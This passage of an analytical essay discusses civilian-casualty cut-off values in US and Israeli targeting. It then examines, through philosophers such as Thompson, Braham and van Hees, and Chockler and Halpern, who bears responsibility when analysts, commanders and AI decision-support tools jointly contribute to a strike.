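The cut-off value is a policy choice. The President or the Secretary of Defense can set one for an operation, and if they do not, a regional commander may, so the number has varied from war to war. *The New York Times* reported in July 2003 that, during the invasion of Iraq, commanders needed approval from Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld for any air strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. They proposed more than 50 such strikes, and Rumsfeld approved all of them.

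That record shows that strikes can still go ahead after the decision is sent upwards. The cut-off may still have had an effect, because planners may have changed other strikes to keep the estimate at 30 or below, and those strikes would not be among the 50.

*USA Today* reported in April 2016 that the Pentagon had loosened its rules for the campaign against Islamic State so that, in some areas, commanders could approve strikes that might cause up to 10 civilian casualties. The limit depended on the target's value and location. According to *Defense Daily*, Lloyd Austin, a general who later became Secretary of Defense, gave flexibility to field commanders who wanted to strike but were constrained by such a limit.

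The US military dropped the cut-off value from its doctrine in 2018, Defense Daily reports, though that year's targeting doctrine still provided for referring strikes up the chain of command. Sarah Holewinski, who advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff on human rights from 2016 to 2018 and later ran Human Rights Watch's Washington office, regretted the loss. She told Defense Daily that without a cut-off or something like it, there is no "forcing mechanism" to make officials discuss before a campaign what civilian harm is acceptable.

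Reports on Israel's war in Gaza describe much higher limits. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published *‘Lavender’* in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. Two of them said that early in the war the army had permitted killing up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant marked by the AI system Lavender. They said the army had several times authorised killing more than 100 civilians for a battalion or brigade commander.

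In December 2024, Kingsley, Odenheimer and colleagues reported in *The New York Times* that an order issued on 7 October 2023, within hours of the Hamas attack, allowed mid-ranking officers to approve strikes that risked killing up to 20 civilians. They found that in earlier Gaza conflicts, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt. Officers could sometimes risk up to five deaths, and only rarely ten or more.

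The Israel Defense Forces disputed Abraham's account. They said officers assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm of each target individually, not by category, and the army does not strike when the expected harm is excessive. They denied any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. In response to the *Times*, the military acknowledged that its rules had changed after 7 October but said its forces had continued to act lawfully.

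These figures aren't exactly comparable to American ones, because the US estimate counts the injured as well as the dead, while the Israeli reports mostly refer to people killed. But the figures do show how raising a limit affects responsibility. With a cut-off of 20, the decision on the daytime strike in the worked example would also stay with the local commander. The office workers would be in just as much danger, but fewer senior officers would have to examine or sign the plan.

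### Who owns the number

Suppose the night strike goes ahead and injures twelve people in the office building instead of the estimated four. Many people contributed to that estimate. Weapons specialists supplied the radius, researchers at Oak Ridge supplied the population density, and an imagery analyst may have judged what the building was. A weaponeer chose the bomb and fuze. The collateral damage analyst measured the distances, selected a row in each table and perhaps used software for the arithmetic, and the commander accepted the result.

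Some of these responsibilities are fairly clear. The analyst must have completed an approved course, passed two exams and shown under supervision that they can make accurate estimates. An analyst who measured from the wrong corner, or listed the offices as a warehouse, has made a mistake that others can check for. The specialists are responsible for their tables being accurate in general. The commander is responsible for relying on the estimate, and should have heard about its assumptions and uncertainty.

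Cases are harder when each contribution is reasonable but they don't fit together. Suppose families who fled their homes have been sleeping in the offices. A density of 1 person per 1,000 square feet may be right for an ordinary office at night, and the analyst may have selected the correct row and measured perfectly, but someone still needed to ask whether this was an ordinary office. If the analyst knew about the families and didn't mention them, the analyst is at fault. If the commander was told that the estimate assumed normal office use in a city full of displaced people and asked nothing further, much of the responsibility passes to the commander.

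Errors in the tables are hard to detect from a single strike. If the estimate is four casualties and the strike causes twelve, the table could be wrong or the result could be chance. Investigators would have to compare many estimates with the actual results. A critic quoted by Defense Daily said that the process "has never been calibrated with real world data". The critic argued that calibration could also help armed forces, because commanders would have more freedom to act where the model overestimates harm, and systematic underestimates could be corrected. The Pentagon told Defense Daily that the process is rigorous and that it routinely updates the method with analysis of weapons and strikes. It saw no need for statistics on the effectiveness of its estimation software.

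### When AI supplies the figures

The American procedure works with or without an automated tool, so an investigator who has the worksheet and tables can redo a calculation by hand. This becomes harder if an AI model supplies one of the inputs, for instance by estimating from phone signals and drone video how many people are in a building. The multiplication would be just as simple, but the investigator would also need a record of the model's version and data.

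Such a model might improve on a table by detecting the families in the office building, whom the usual night-time density would miss. It might also undercount them if the children had no phones or the network was down. The Joint Chiefs of Staff assign the weapons-data group to validate tools that calculate effects radii. Population figures can enter the estimate less formally, because commands may use "current intelligence" in place of the table. An AI estimate of who is inside could probably enter the same way, leaving it unclear whether the model's developers, the analyst or the command had vouched for it.

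Abraham's sources described an automated method of this general kind. Software took the number of people who had lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who the army thought had left. If it thought half had left, a house that normally held ten people counted as holding five. Kingsley and colleagues also reported that the military often relied on a simple statistical model that used phone activity across a wider area. In reply to Abraham's findings, the Israeli military said it used various assessment methods and intelligence sources to make its estimates as accurate as possible.

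A neighbourhood average can be wrong for every house it covers. Suppose a street has ten houses, each home to ten people before the war, and five of the families have left. The average is now five people per house, but five houses contain ten people and five are empty. With a cut-off of five, an officer could approve a strike on any of them. If the army waits until a militant is at home, it will tend to strike the occupied houses, so the method will underestimate deaths even though the average is correct for the street, and an approver who sees only the average cannot detect the error.

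### A shared method or a substitute for judgment

The case for a fixed method is strong. Analysts who follow the same steps should reach similar results, and a commander who moves between regions doesn't have to learn a new meaning of "low". Investigators can check the worksheet, and the cut-off makes people pause before the most dangerous strikes. The legal scholar Gregory McNeal argues in *The U.S. Practice of Collateral Damage Estimation and Mitigation* that the process dramatically reduces collateral damage and ensures a high level of political accountability when forces follow it in planned operations. Without a fixed method, commanders would still have to guess how many civilians a bomb might hurt, but they would probably do so less carefully and leave less evidence.

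Military authorities present the estimate as one input to a decision. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that a Level 5 estimate must never appear as a precise "casualty count", and that other considerations may outweigh it. The French armed forces' joint doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), describes estimation as "a decision-support tool rather than a restrictive framework". Critics can accept this and still worry that an officer who has to approve dozens of targets may treat an estimate of four casualties, against a limit of five, as enough to decide the matter.

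A limit on expected civilian harm also gives planners a reason to bring their estimate below it. They can lower the estimate by attacking at night, choosing a smaller bomb or moving the aiming point, all of which may protect people. They can also lower it by deciding that the neighbouring building is stronger than it looks, or that a wall will shield it from the blast. If those judgments are wrong, the estimate falls without the strike becoming any safer. The commander sees the same number in either case, and has to look at the worksheet to find out how the planners reached it.

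## The problem of many hands

If the warehouse turns out to hold flour, everyone who helped plan and approve the strike can truthfully point to something somebody else did. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980).

### The top, the organisation or the individual

Thompson argues against two common answers. In the hierarchical model, responsibility falls on the person highest in the chain of authority. The argument for human approval is similar, since it also picks one person by position to answer for what everybody did. But a superior may have had no realistic way to learn of a subordinate's mistake or prevent it. The model can also shield people who did wrong. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), Thompson describes the ritual in which a leader "takes responsibility", suffers few consequences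 and often ends the search for others at fault. If the commander took sole blame for the warehouse on television, reporters might never ask why nobody requested vetting.

In the collective model, either everyone involved is equally responsible or only the organisation is. This avoids making a scapegoat of one officer, and an organisation can usually pay more compensation and carry out more reforms than any individual. Thompson (2017) replies in *Designing Responsibility* that the model ignores differences between members. Under this model, an analyst who warned that the lorries might be carrying food would deserve the same blame as one who hid such doubts. Individuals would also still bear the consequences, because a fine comes out of someone's budget and someone has to make the reforms. Thompson doesn't object to fining or condemning organisations, as long as individuals are held responsible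 too.

The alternative is personal responsibility, which rests on the usual conditions of causation, knowledge and freedom to choose. Thompson thinks officials meet these conditions more often than people suppose, because people accept poor excuses. One is "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have", which is often true in organisations, where staff are replaceable. But if it excuses the analyst, it also excuses every possible replacement, so nobody is responsible.

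Ignorance is an excuse only for someone who didn't choose to stay ignorant and wasn't negligent. Thompson imagines an oil executive who doesn't know that a drilling team is neglecting procedures. The executive can be responsible without having foreseen that team's particular lapse, because teams under strong pressure to finish quickly are likely to compromise on safety. A commander who demands fifty new targets a day should likewise expect some analysts to overstate their confidence. Officials who say they "had no choice" usually mean that all their options were bad, like those of Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. These officials are still responsible for the option they chose.

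Describing the outcome narrowly also helps. Thompson observes that perhaps no individual caused all the environmental damage from an oil spill, but particular people failed to take the usual precautions when drilling the well. Similarly, an investigator who can't determine who killed the warehouse workers may be able to determine who decided that the target didn't need vetting.

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in societies that rely on computers, and all four could arise in the housing office that refused the emergency grant. The first is the problem of many hands. The second is the belief that all software has bugs, which the contractor can use to treat the merged file as bad luck. The third is blaming the computer, as the manager can do by telling the applicant that "the system" flagged her. The fourth is ownership without liability, where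 a company owns and sells software but does not have to pay for the harm it causes. Excuses like these often contain some truth. Bugs are inevitable, but a programmer may still have been careless about a particular one.

### How everyone might have an excuse

Thompson and Nissenbaum describe a difficulty in finding the responsible people. Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart define the problem of many hands more strictly. According to a review of their book *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the problem occurs when one can reasonably hold a group morally responsible for an outcome but not any of its members.

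The argument that such cases exist goes roughly like this:

1. A person deserves blame for an outcome only if they contributed to it, knew or should have known what they were doing, had enough control to act differently, and did something wrong.
2. When an organisation divides up its work, each contributor may fail to meet at least one of these conditions.
3. So it can happen that no individual deserves blame.
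4. The group as a whole may still have had the knowledge and the control to prevent the harm.
5. In that case, the group is responsible and no member is.

Suppose a liaison officer has heard from aid agencies about the displaced families sleeping in the offices near the warehouse, but the strike is secret, so the officer has no chance to prevent it. The collateral damage analyst contributes to the strike and has some control over it, but correctly follows a procedure that treats the building as ordinary offices. The commander has the most control and asks sensible questions, but nobody on the staff has heard about the families. A single person with the liaison officer's knowledge and the commander's authority would deserve blame for going ahead.

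*Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva 2024), a survey of the debate, describes a case that the philosopher Philip Pettit made prominent. On 6 March 1987 a ferry sank in the English Channel and nearly two hundred people drowned. The official inquiry found that the ferry company had been extremely sloppy, with poor routines for checking and management. But the courts could not identify any individual whose fault seemed serious enough to match the disaster, and nobody received what might seem an appropriate penalty.

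The weak point in the argument is its second premise, that each contributor *may* have an excuse. Whether they do depends on the details. In the example, somebody decided that liaison officers would not learn of planned strikes and that targeteers would not routinely ask them about displaced people. If that person could have foreseen the danger, they are to blame.

### A decision that nobody supports

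Pettit and Christian List give a different kind of example, the discursive dilemma. Three members of an employee-owned firm must decide whether to cut everyone's pay to pay for new safety measures. They agree to make the cut only if a majority answers yes to each of three questions: whether the danger is serious, whether the measures would work, and whether the workers can bear the loss.

| | Is the danger serious? | Would the measures work? | Can workers bear the loss? | Cut pay? |
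|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Member B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority on each question | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Yes, by the agreed rule** |

Each question passes by two votes to one, so the firm cuts pay even though all three members oppose the cut. If Member A had answered yes to everything, the firm would still cut pay, with two of the three members opposed. An employee who wants to know who is to blame for the cut will find that each member's votes in the table consistently support rejecting it.

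A military decision pipeline can produce a similar result without a vote. Suppose the intelligence analyst is sure the warehouse holds missiles but thinks the houses are too close. The collateral damage analyst estimates little collateral damage but suspects the lorries carry food. The weapons specialist knows the bomb will destroy the building but believes the enemy no longer uses the site. Each specialist reports only on their own field, so the commander receives three favourable answers and doesn't learn that all three would have advised against the strike.

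Whether anyone is responsible in such cases depends on what each participant could reasonably have done. In *Voids or Fragmentation* (2018), Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees set three conditions for being responsible for an outcome. The person must be capable of planning and of telling right from wrong. Their conduct must have contributed causally to the outcome (the next section covers how to test this). And they must have had a reasonable alternative that would have made them less likely to contribute. A responsibility void is an outcome for which nobody meets all three conditions.

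On this account, the pay-cut committee need not produce a void. Member A could have made the cut less likely by voting no on every question, including the two where A believed the answer was yes. Pettit finds a void because he assumes that members may not reasonably vote against their beliefs. Braham and van Hees think they may, and call the alleged void *normative* because it exists only if a moral rule forbids such voting. Duijf and Van De Putte, in *The problem of no hands*, also trace the disagreement to whether members may vote untruthfully.

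This way out would be dangerous in targeting. An intelligence analyst who thinks a warehouse is too close to houses shouldn't falsely report that it is empty. The analyst can object without lying if the folder has room for opinions on matters outside their field or if the commander asks each specialist whether they would go ahead. An analyst who had such an opportunity and stayed silent has a much weaker excuse.

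### Voids and fragments

A void can also arise because everyone has a false but justified belief. If the enemy had carefully disguised a food store as a missile store, perhaps nobody who was fooled did anything wrong. Braham and van Hees call this an *epistemic* void. They had earlier argued that the conditions for one are too peculiar to worry about in committees, but they concede that the argument is not very convincing in other settings.

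Their own example of a void outside committees involves two friends who have arranged to meet but forgot to settle where. There are two equally likely places, Grand Central Station and Café Central, and each friend has to guess. They guess differently and miss each other. Neither is responsible, because neither had a choice that would have made this less likely. If two military staffs each assume that the other has searched the no-strike list, the case looks similar, but both had a reasonable alternative because either could have phoned the other. Even the friends look less innocent if we go back to the moment when they forgot to agree on a place, so whether there is a void often depends on how far back we look.

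Braham and van Hees also prove a theorem about procedures that combine several people's choices, whether in one vote or in a chain of decisions. They define a dictator as someone who can bring about any of the possible outcomes, whatever the others do. If a procedure has no dictator, then in at least one possible course of events, either some feature of the outcome has no one responsible for it (a void), or the people responsible are not all responsible for the same features (which they call fragmentation).

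A hiring committee's vote can fragment responsibility for the result. The candidates are Ben and Alice, who study social choice theory, and Charlie, an econometrician. The vote is a three-way tie, and the chairman, who voted for Ben, breaks it in his favour. The member who voted for Alice is partly responsible for the department hiring a social choice theorist, but not for it hiring a man. The member who voted for Charlie is responsible for the department hiring a man, but not for his field. Only the chairman is responsible for every feature of the result.

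In this sense a commander is not a dictator, because the commander can stop the strike on the warehouse but cannot make it a strike on a missile store if the building contains flour. When no single person controls everything, Braham and van Hees would rather accept fragmentation than voids, since a void lets culpable managers escape responsibility. For the warehouse, this would mean that the commander is responsible for deciding to attack on the available evidence, while the analyst is responsible for calling the building a missile store. The drawback is that people will argue about whose part was worse, and someone who wants to avoid blame can exploit that.

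The theorem shows only that some combination of choices would produce a void or fragmentation. People might never make those choices, so the theorem doesn't establish how common voids are. The model also leaves out formal roles and assumes that people know the relevant facts, but the trouble in the warehouse case began because they didn't.

### Objections to the gap

Responsibility need not shrink when people share it. If two people hold a door shut while someone inside a burning room tries to get out, neither is only half responsible for the death. Thompson's *The Problem of Many Hands* (2004, a reprint of the 1980 essay) holds that one official can be more responsible than another without each having a proportionate share, of the kind a court might use to divide compensation. Writers on responsibility gaps, however, often treat responsibility as an amount. Pettit describes a deficit in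 the moral "accounting books", and Da Silva defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility people intuitively want to assign and how much the leading theories allow.

Thompson still sees a limit to individual blame. Even after investigators have blamed everyone they can, the harm from a great disaster may seem to exceed the sum of what those people did. This mismatch may not need a special explanation, because harm can be far out of proportion to fault even when only one person is involved. A driver who glances at a phone for two seconds can kill a family. A large harm that results from small faults is therefore weak evidence that another wrongdoer is missing.

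A more practical objection is that people can deserve blame for designing a pipeline in which everyone will predictably have an excuse, or for continuing to work in one. In *Restoring Responsibility*, Thompson argues that officials are responsible for their decisions and for the conditions in which they make them. An analyst who knows that doubts never reach the commander, but keeps filing confident entries without complaint, is partly why the commander doesn't know about them. A junior analyst may have little power to change this, but the head of the intelligence staff has more.

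But pipelines also have many designers. Some have retired, and others either didn't know about a defect or couldn't fix it. Thompson therefore proposes appointing overseers now, with a specific duty to monitor how the organisation works and make or recommend changes. If they neglect this duty, they will clearly be to blame for the neglect, even if many people cause the next disaster. Overseers must know the organisation well and be independent enough to resist pressure. These requirements can conflict, because much inside knowledge comes from friendships with the people under scrutiny.

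An inquiry that aims to prevent future failures still needs to name individuals. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 chose not to assign individual blame, and a co-chair later explained that a list of bad actors "would have blown the commission apart". Thompson argues that this choice weakened its recommendations. The commission blamed a "failure of imagination" and wrote that "information was not shared", but a reader who wanted to redesign the relevant jobs needed to know who had failed to share it and why. If an inquiry into the warehouse reported "a failure of coordination", it would have the same defect.

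Some philosophers think the organisation itself can fill the gap. Pettit thinks holding corporate bodies responsible is the only possible way to guard against deficits of responsibility. He thinks an agent is fit to be held responsible if it faces a significant choice, can judge the options on evidence and controls what it does. The firm in the table might qualify, since it has a procedure for answering questions and acts on the answers even when every member disagrees with them. An air force that collects intelligence, forms a view of a building and sends aircraft might qualify too.

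Critics doubt that a group can be a moral agent, and Da Silva notes that a corporation cannot feel pain, so punishing it will not satisfy people who want someone to suffer. Thompson thinks the dispute matters less than it seems to, because a government can fine or condemn an organisation whether or not it is a moral agent. If the organisation is responsible, there may be no gap in Da Silva's sense, because somebody bears the responsibility. But the problem remains by van de Poel and his colleagues' definition, which is that the organisation is responsible while none of its members are.

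Sometimes the decision involves several organisations. A military pipeline, for example, may involve a software company, several intelligence agencies and an ally's air force. Van de Poel and his colleagues use the term "occasional collections" for sets of people or bodies that have no common aim but could reasonably form a group to prevent harm. If the company knows that its program confuses food lorries with military ones, and the air force knows that it will use the program near a port, they may share a duty to talk to each other before anyone selects a target.

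### When one contributor is a machine

None of the cases so far depends on a computer that can learn. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a responsibility gap of their own. One of his examples, which Da Silva quotes, is a program that learns to recognise lung cancer in microscope images of biopsies. Its makers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer but took much less care to prevent false alarms, which can cause patients great financial, practical and emotional harm. Matthias worries that if the program's behaviour comes from what it has learned rather than from rules someone wrote, nobody may have enough control over it to be responsible for what it does.

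However, someone in the example does seem to be responsible. That person decided to accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer missed cancers, and can explain and defend that decision even if nobody can explain why the program gave a particular patient a false alarm.

Robert Sparrow applied the worry to "killer robots" in 2007. If an autonomous weapon attacks the wrong people, perhaps neither its developers nor the officer who sent it could have controlled or foreseen that, and punishing the weapon would be pointless. Sparrow called for a ban on such weapons, partly to avoid responsibility gaps.

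Johannes Himmelreich is sceptical about these gaps. In Da Silva's account, he defines a gap as a case where something that is only a minimal agent does a thing, nobody is responsible for it, and a person who had done the same thing would have been. A flood leaves no gap under this definition because it isn't even a minimal agent. Himmelreich doubts that nobody is responsible in as many cases as people think, because someone such as a commander may have had enough control to be responsible for what the machine did.

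Königs goes further and calls the gap a "philosophical mirage", arguing that harm from AI results from the recklessness or malice of the people who develop or use it. In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, he challenges pessimists about gaps to explain when they occur and why they would matter.

Much of this disagreement concerns what counts as control. Someone who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground cannot predict which child it will bite, but is responsible for the bite. The sceptics are persuasive about AI systems that people deploy just as carelessly, but less so when developers have tested a system carefully, users have followed sensible instructions, and it still fails in a way nobody knew was possible. Holland Michel argues that nobody deserves blame for failing to fix a problem nobody knew about. One could call the resulting harm a responsibility gap or simply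 an accident, like a death during competent surgery.

Some writers accept that responsibility gaps exist and want someone to fill them, for example by having the commander take responsibility for the machine. Maximilian Kiener points out that if the commander is already blameworthy, there is no gap to fill, and if not, volunteering can't make the commander blameworthy. He thinks a person can still volunteer to accept the consequences that a guilty party would have faced. John Danaher, by contrast, thinks some gaps are worth having, because when every option will harm someone, it can be better to delegate the choice to a machine than to make a person live with it. That argument is hard to make to the relatives of someone killed in a strike, who may want an explanation more than they want the commander to feel guilty.

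*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that the responsibility gap is a set of problems. Suppose a program connected some lorries with an intercepted message and labelled a warehouse a missile store.

- A *culpability gap* exists if nobody deserves blame for the wrong label.
- A *moral accountability gap* exists if the staff can no longer understand and explain to one another why they treated the building as a target.
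- A *public accountability gap* exists if citizens cannot get reasons for the strike from officials.
- An *active responsibility gap* exists if the people who build and use the program don't understand how their own work relates to what it does, and so don't see what they ought to be looking out for.

Da Silva objects that these problems have different causes and that giving them one name could mislead people into expecting one solution. A program that gave clear reasons for its labels might help officials explain the strike to the public, but it would not make anyone culpable. The distinction still helps test the argument for human approval. If the commander can find out what the program did, the commander's signature could give the public somebody to question, even if the commander deserves no blame.

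### Who answers for decision support

Sparrow's weapon acts without anyone's approval. Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, argues that a system that only advises a commander can also leave a gap in responsibility, even though the commander decides. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to expert commentators, and the program estimated the chance that a human would play it at one in 10,000. The move later proved decisive.

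Simpson imagines a military program with the same talent. It recommends sending tanks into a town where standard tactics call for infantry on foot. The commander can't judge the plan by the usual principles, because it contradicts them. She knows only how reliable the program generally is, and establishing that was the job of the people who tested and approved it. Simpson argues that so long as she uses the program as they directed, she deserves no blame if the plan fails and no praise if it succeeds. He extends both conclusions to recommendations that aren't surprising. Responsibility moves from commanders to the people and institutions that authorise and regulate the program. If they accepted only proportionate risks, perhaps nobody deserves blame.

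Simpson's argument works better for plans than for claims of fact. Nobody can check in advance whether an unorthodox attack will succeed, but a commander can often check whether a warehouse holds missiles by asking for vetting or another look from a drone. A program that is right about 95 warehouses in a hundred may still be wrong about a particular one, and local evidence might reveal the error, so the program's general reliability doesn't excuse a commander who could have checked and didn't.

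In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler rejects the idea that AI takes responsibility away from commanders. He argues that any accountability gap results from an institution's deliberate or negligent choice. He compares trusting an algorithm without questioning it to ordering fire on the basis of an unverified report, and he warns that layers of computation and confidence scores can make leaders feel that a killing was technically authorised rather than their own act. His model is the US Navy, which may relieve a captain of command after a negligent collision even if she was asleep in her cabin, because she is responsible for building a crew that can act properly without her.

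The navy's practice is a demanding form of accountability, but it doesn't show that the captain deserves blame. She may have trained her crew as well as anyone could. Simpson and Filler could therefore both be right about an officer who loses her command because of her position but is morally blameless. They also agree that much of the important judgment will move to an earlier stage, when people decide which systems to use and set limits on them. That stage also involves many hands, including engineers, testers, procurement officials and lawyers, so moving responsibility there doesn't settle which of them should answer.

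Holland Michel describes how an error could pass through such a chain. A false detection leads analysts to overrate a target, planners assign weapons to it, and civilians die. If the people at each stage couldn't have detected the original error, the final decision-maker probably couldn't either. He also warns against assuming that AI would ruin a system that works well now. Drone strikes have killed civilians because the cameras were too poor to show that the figures on the screen weren't soldiers, and nobody ultimately answered for the deaths.

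### Telling the two gaps apart

A pipeline that includes AI can have a responsibility gap because a machine cannot deserve blame, because the organisation has divided the work badly, or both. Himmelreich's definition suggests distinguishing these causes by asking whether somebody would be to blame if a human replaced the machine, received the same information and produced the same output.

Suppose the program labelled the warehouse a missile store although the imagery clearly showed sacks of flour. A human analyst who did this would deserve blame for carelessness, but the program can't deserve blame. If the people who built, tested and chose the program all acted reasonably, no one is to blame for the label, and this gap in responsibility exists because the contributor was a machine. If they knew that the program often ignored such evidence, they are to blame and there is no gap.

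Now suppose the program correctly reported that it had no information on who was sleeping in the offices, but the report went to a team that handled only the warehouse. A conscientious human in the program's place would have filed the same report, and the team would still have ignored it, as its instructions required. In this case the responsibility gap, if there is one, comes from the division of labour.

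The two can also occur together. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, part of a debate about automated cars, argues that finding the humans behind a machine may not be enough, because the cars often come from complex networks of developers with no clear hierarchy. An armed force could answer the worry about machines by ruling that its software never bears responsibility and that the people who supply and use it always do, but it would still have to decide which of several hundred people were responsible.

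The remedies therefore differ. To deal with a program's mistakes, the force needs someone accountable for testing the program and putting it into service. To deal with cases like the report about the offices, it needs someone whose job is to notice information that neither of two teams is handling. Better software wouldn't do that job unless somebody had first decided who should receive its warnings, and an extra signature at the end wouldn't help if the warning never reached the person signing.

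## How much one contribution causes

The second premise of the argument for human approval is that the approver's decision affects what happens. The commander who signed for the warehouse strike might doubt this, because analysts had already concluded what the building was, a program may have ranked it near the top of the list, and a deputy would have signed if the commander had been ill. Braham and van Hees hold people responsible only for outcomes they causally contributed to, so it could be a defence that the commander's signature made no difference.

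### Two tests for a cause

Lawyers usually start with the but-for test, under which a contribution is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. No aircraft would have attacked without the commander's signature, and nobody would have nominated the warehouse without the analyst's entry, so both are causes. The test doesn't limit the number of causes, so the commander's signature doesn't stop the analyst's entry from being one.

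The but-for test fails when there are more causes than the outcome needed. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, describe an election that Mr B wins by 11 votes to 0. If any one voter had switched, he would still have won by 10 to 1, so according to the test no vote caused his victory. In another example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if hers hadn't, but it seems absurd to deny that Suzy broke it. A commander who does something a deputy would otherwise have done is in Suzy's position. The excuse "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have", which Thompson rejects, relies on the but-for test in the kind of case where it fails.

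Many legal scholars prefer the NESS test, which Richard Wright proposed in 1985. According to *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*, Wright built on work by Hart, Tony Honoré and the philosopher J. L. Mackie. Under the test, a contribution is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set. This means that some group of the conditions actually present was enough to produce the outcome, but would not have been enough without the contribution.

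In the 11–0 election, any six votes are enough for Mr B to win but five are not, so each vote in a set of six is necessary to that set. Every vote belongs to some set of six, so every vote is a cause. Suzy's throw is also a cause, because an accurate throw and an intact bottle are together enough for the bottle to break. Billy's throw is not a cause, because the bottle was already broken when his rock arrived.

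Turton (2015), in *Using NESS to overcome the confusion*, calls the but-for test "conceptually inadequate" as a test of causation. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, report that most scholars think Wright's analysis improves on Hart and Honoré's. The UK Supreme Court faced the same problem in *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance UK Ltd*, a 2021 case about business losses during the Covid-19 pandemic. Some insurance policies covered only the effects of illness within 25 miles of the business. Because the disease was widespread, an owner could hardly show that the authorities would have acted differently without the local cases. The court accepted that something can be a cause without being either necessary or sufficient by itself.

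### Degrees of responsibility

Both tests give a yes or a no. But a voter in an 11–0 landslide seems to have mattered less than a voter in a 6–5 squeaker, and Chockler and Halpern, who are computer scientists, devised a number to express this:

degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this contribution. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch, making the result 6–5, before one voter's switch could defeat Mr B. So k is 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6. Anything that isn't a cause has a degree of 0.

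| Case | Other changes needed (k) | Degree for each contributor |
|---|---|---|
| A vote of 1,001–0 | 500 | 1/501 |
| A vote of 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 |
| A vote of 6–5 | 0 | 1, for each of the six |
| A strike that needs every approval, and gets them all | 0 | 1 |
| A strike that needs either of two confirmations, and gets both | 1 | 1/2 |

These numbers are not shares of a whole, because the degrees of the six winning voters in the 6–5 election add up to 6. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) restates the definition and warns that the degree, though between 0 and 1, does not act like a probability at all.

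Suppose the strike on the warehouse needs the signatures of an intelligence chief, a component commander and the joint force commander. Any of them could have stopped it by refusing, so each has a degree of 1. If the force adds a fourth required signature, all four officers still have a degree of 1. An officer in a long chain of required approvals therefore can't claim to have caused only a small part of the strike.

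Redundant confirmations dilute causal responsibility. Suppose two intelligence agencies each confirm that the warehouse holds missiles, and the board would have accepted either one's word. Each agency has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, and with ten such agencies each would have 1/10. Oddly, the same arithmetic can give officers less responsibility for refusing a strike than for approving it. If a strike needs two approvals and both officers refuse, either refusal would have been enough to stop it, so each officer has a degree of 1/2 for the warehouse still standing. If both approve, each has a degree of 1 for its destruction.

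The result also depends on which facts we include. Suppose five programs all report that the warehouse holds missiles, and any one report would have satisfied the board. Each report has a degree of 1/5. But if all five programs copied the label from the same database, changing that label would have changed every report, so whoever entered it has a degree of 1. An investigator who didn't know about the database would assign each report 1/5 and overlook the person who entered the label.

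The case of the commander with the willing deputy is harder. Chockler and Halpern show that Suzy's degree of responsibility for the broken bottle can be either 1 or 1/2. It is 1 if we can imagine that she doesn't throw and still hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle. If we rule that out because Billy never misses, we have to imagine that he doesn't throw either, and her degree falls to 1/2. Likewise, the commander's degree depends on whether we hold fixed the fact that the deputy didn't sign, but the commander is a cause of the strike either way.

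### Checks that depend on each other

Armed forces add approvals partly because two people are less likely than one to miss a mistake, but how much this helps depends on whether the second person actually checks.

Suppose 1,000 nominated targets are actually civilian buildings, and each of two reviewers misses 10 per cent of such errors. The first reviewer wrongly passes 100 buildings. If the second checks those 100 independently, 10 get through, or 1 per cent of the 1,000.

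Now suppose the second reviewer can see the first one's verdict and accepts it unchecked 90 per cent of the time. Of the 100 buildings, 90 go through without another look. The second reviewer examines the other 10 and misses one, so 91 get through:

0.1 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.091, or 9.1 per cent

The second review catches 9 errors instead of 90. A third reviewer with the same habit would reduce the 91 remaining errors only to about 83. The strike file would then have three signatures, but the force would be barely safer than with one careful reviewer. Because both existing reviews are required, both reviewers, including the one who usually doesn't look, have a degree of responsibility of 1 for each of the 91 buildings.

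If a program does the first review, its verdict and confidence score may already be on the screen when the human reviewer opens the file. The next section covers experiments on how often people defer to such outputs. AI can also make checks depend on each other even when the reviewers are conscientious. Suppose both reviewers rely on the same program to summarise the imagery, and for 50 of the 1,000 buildings the summary misleads anyone who reads it. Each reviewer also independently misses 50 of the other 950. Tested alone, each still misses 100 in 1,000, or 10 per cent. Together they miss the 50 with misleading summaries plus two or three more, so about 5.3 per cent get through, instead of the 1 per cent expected if all their errors were independent.

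An organisation that tests its reviewers one at a time would not notice this. To detect it, the organisation would have to give both reviewers the same wrong targets and count how many neither reviewer catches.

### How far an approver departs from the machine

An approver who signs whatever the program recommends still has a degree of responsibility of 1 for every strike, because a refusal would have stopped it. Yet replacing this approver with an automatic "yes" would lead to the same strikes. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer a measure that accounts for this second fact. They found Chockler and Halpern's formula unsuitable for their purpose because it applies to a single known set of actions, while a system designer needs to know what the human will contribute on average over many future cases.

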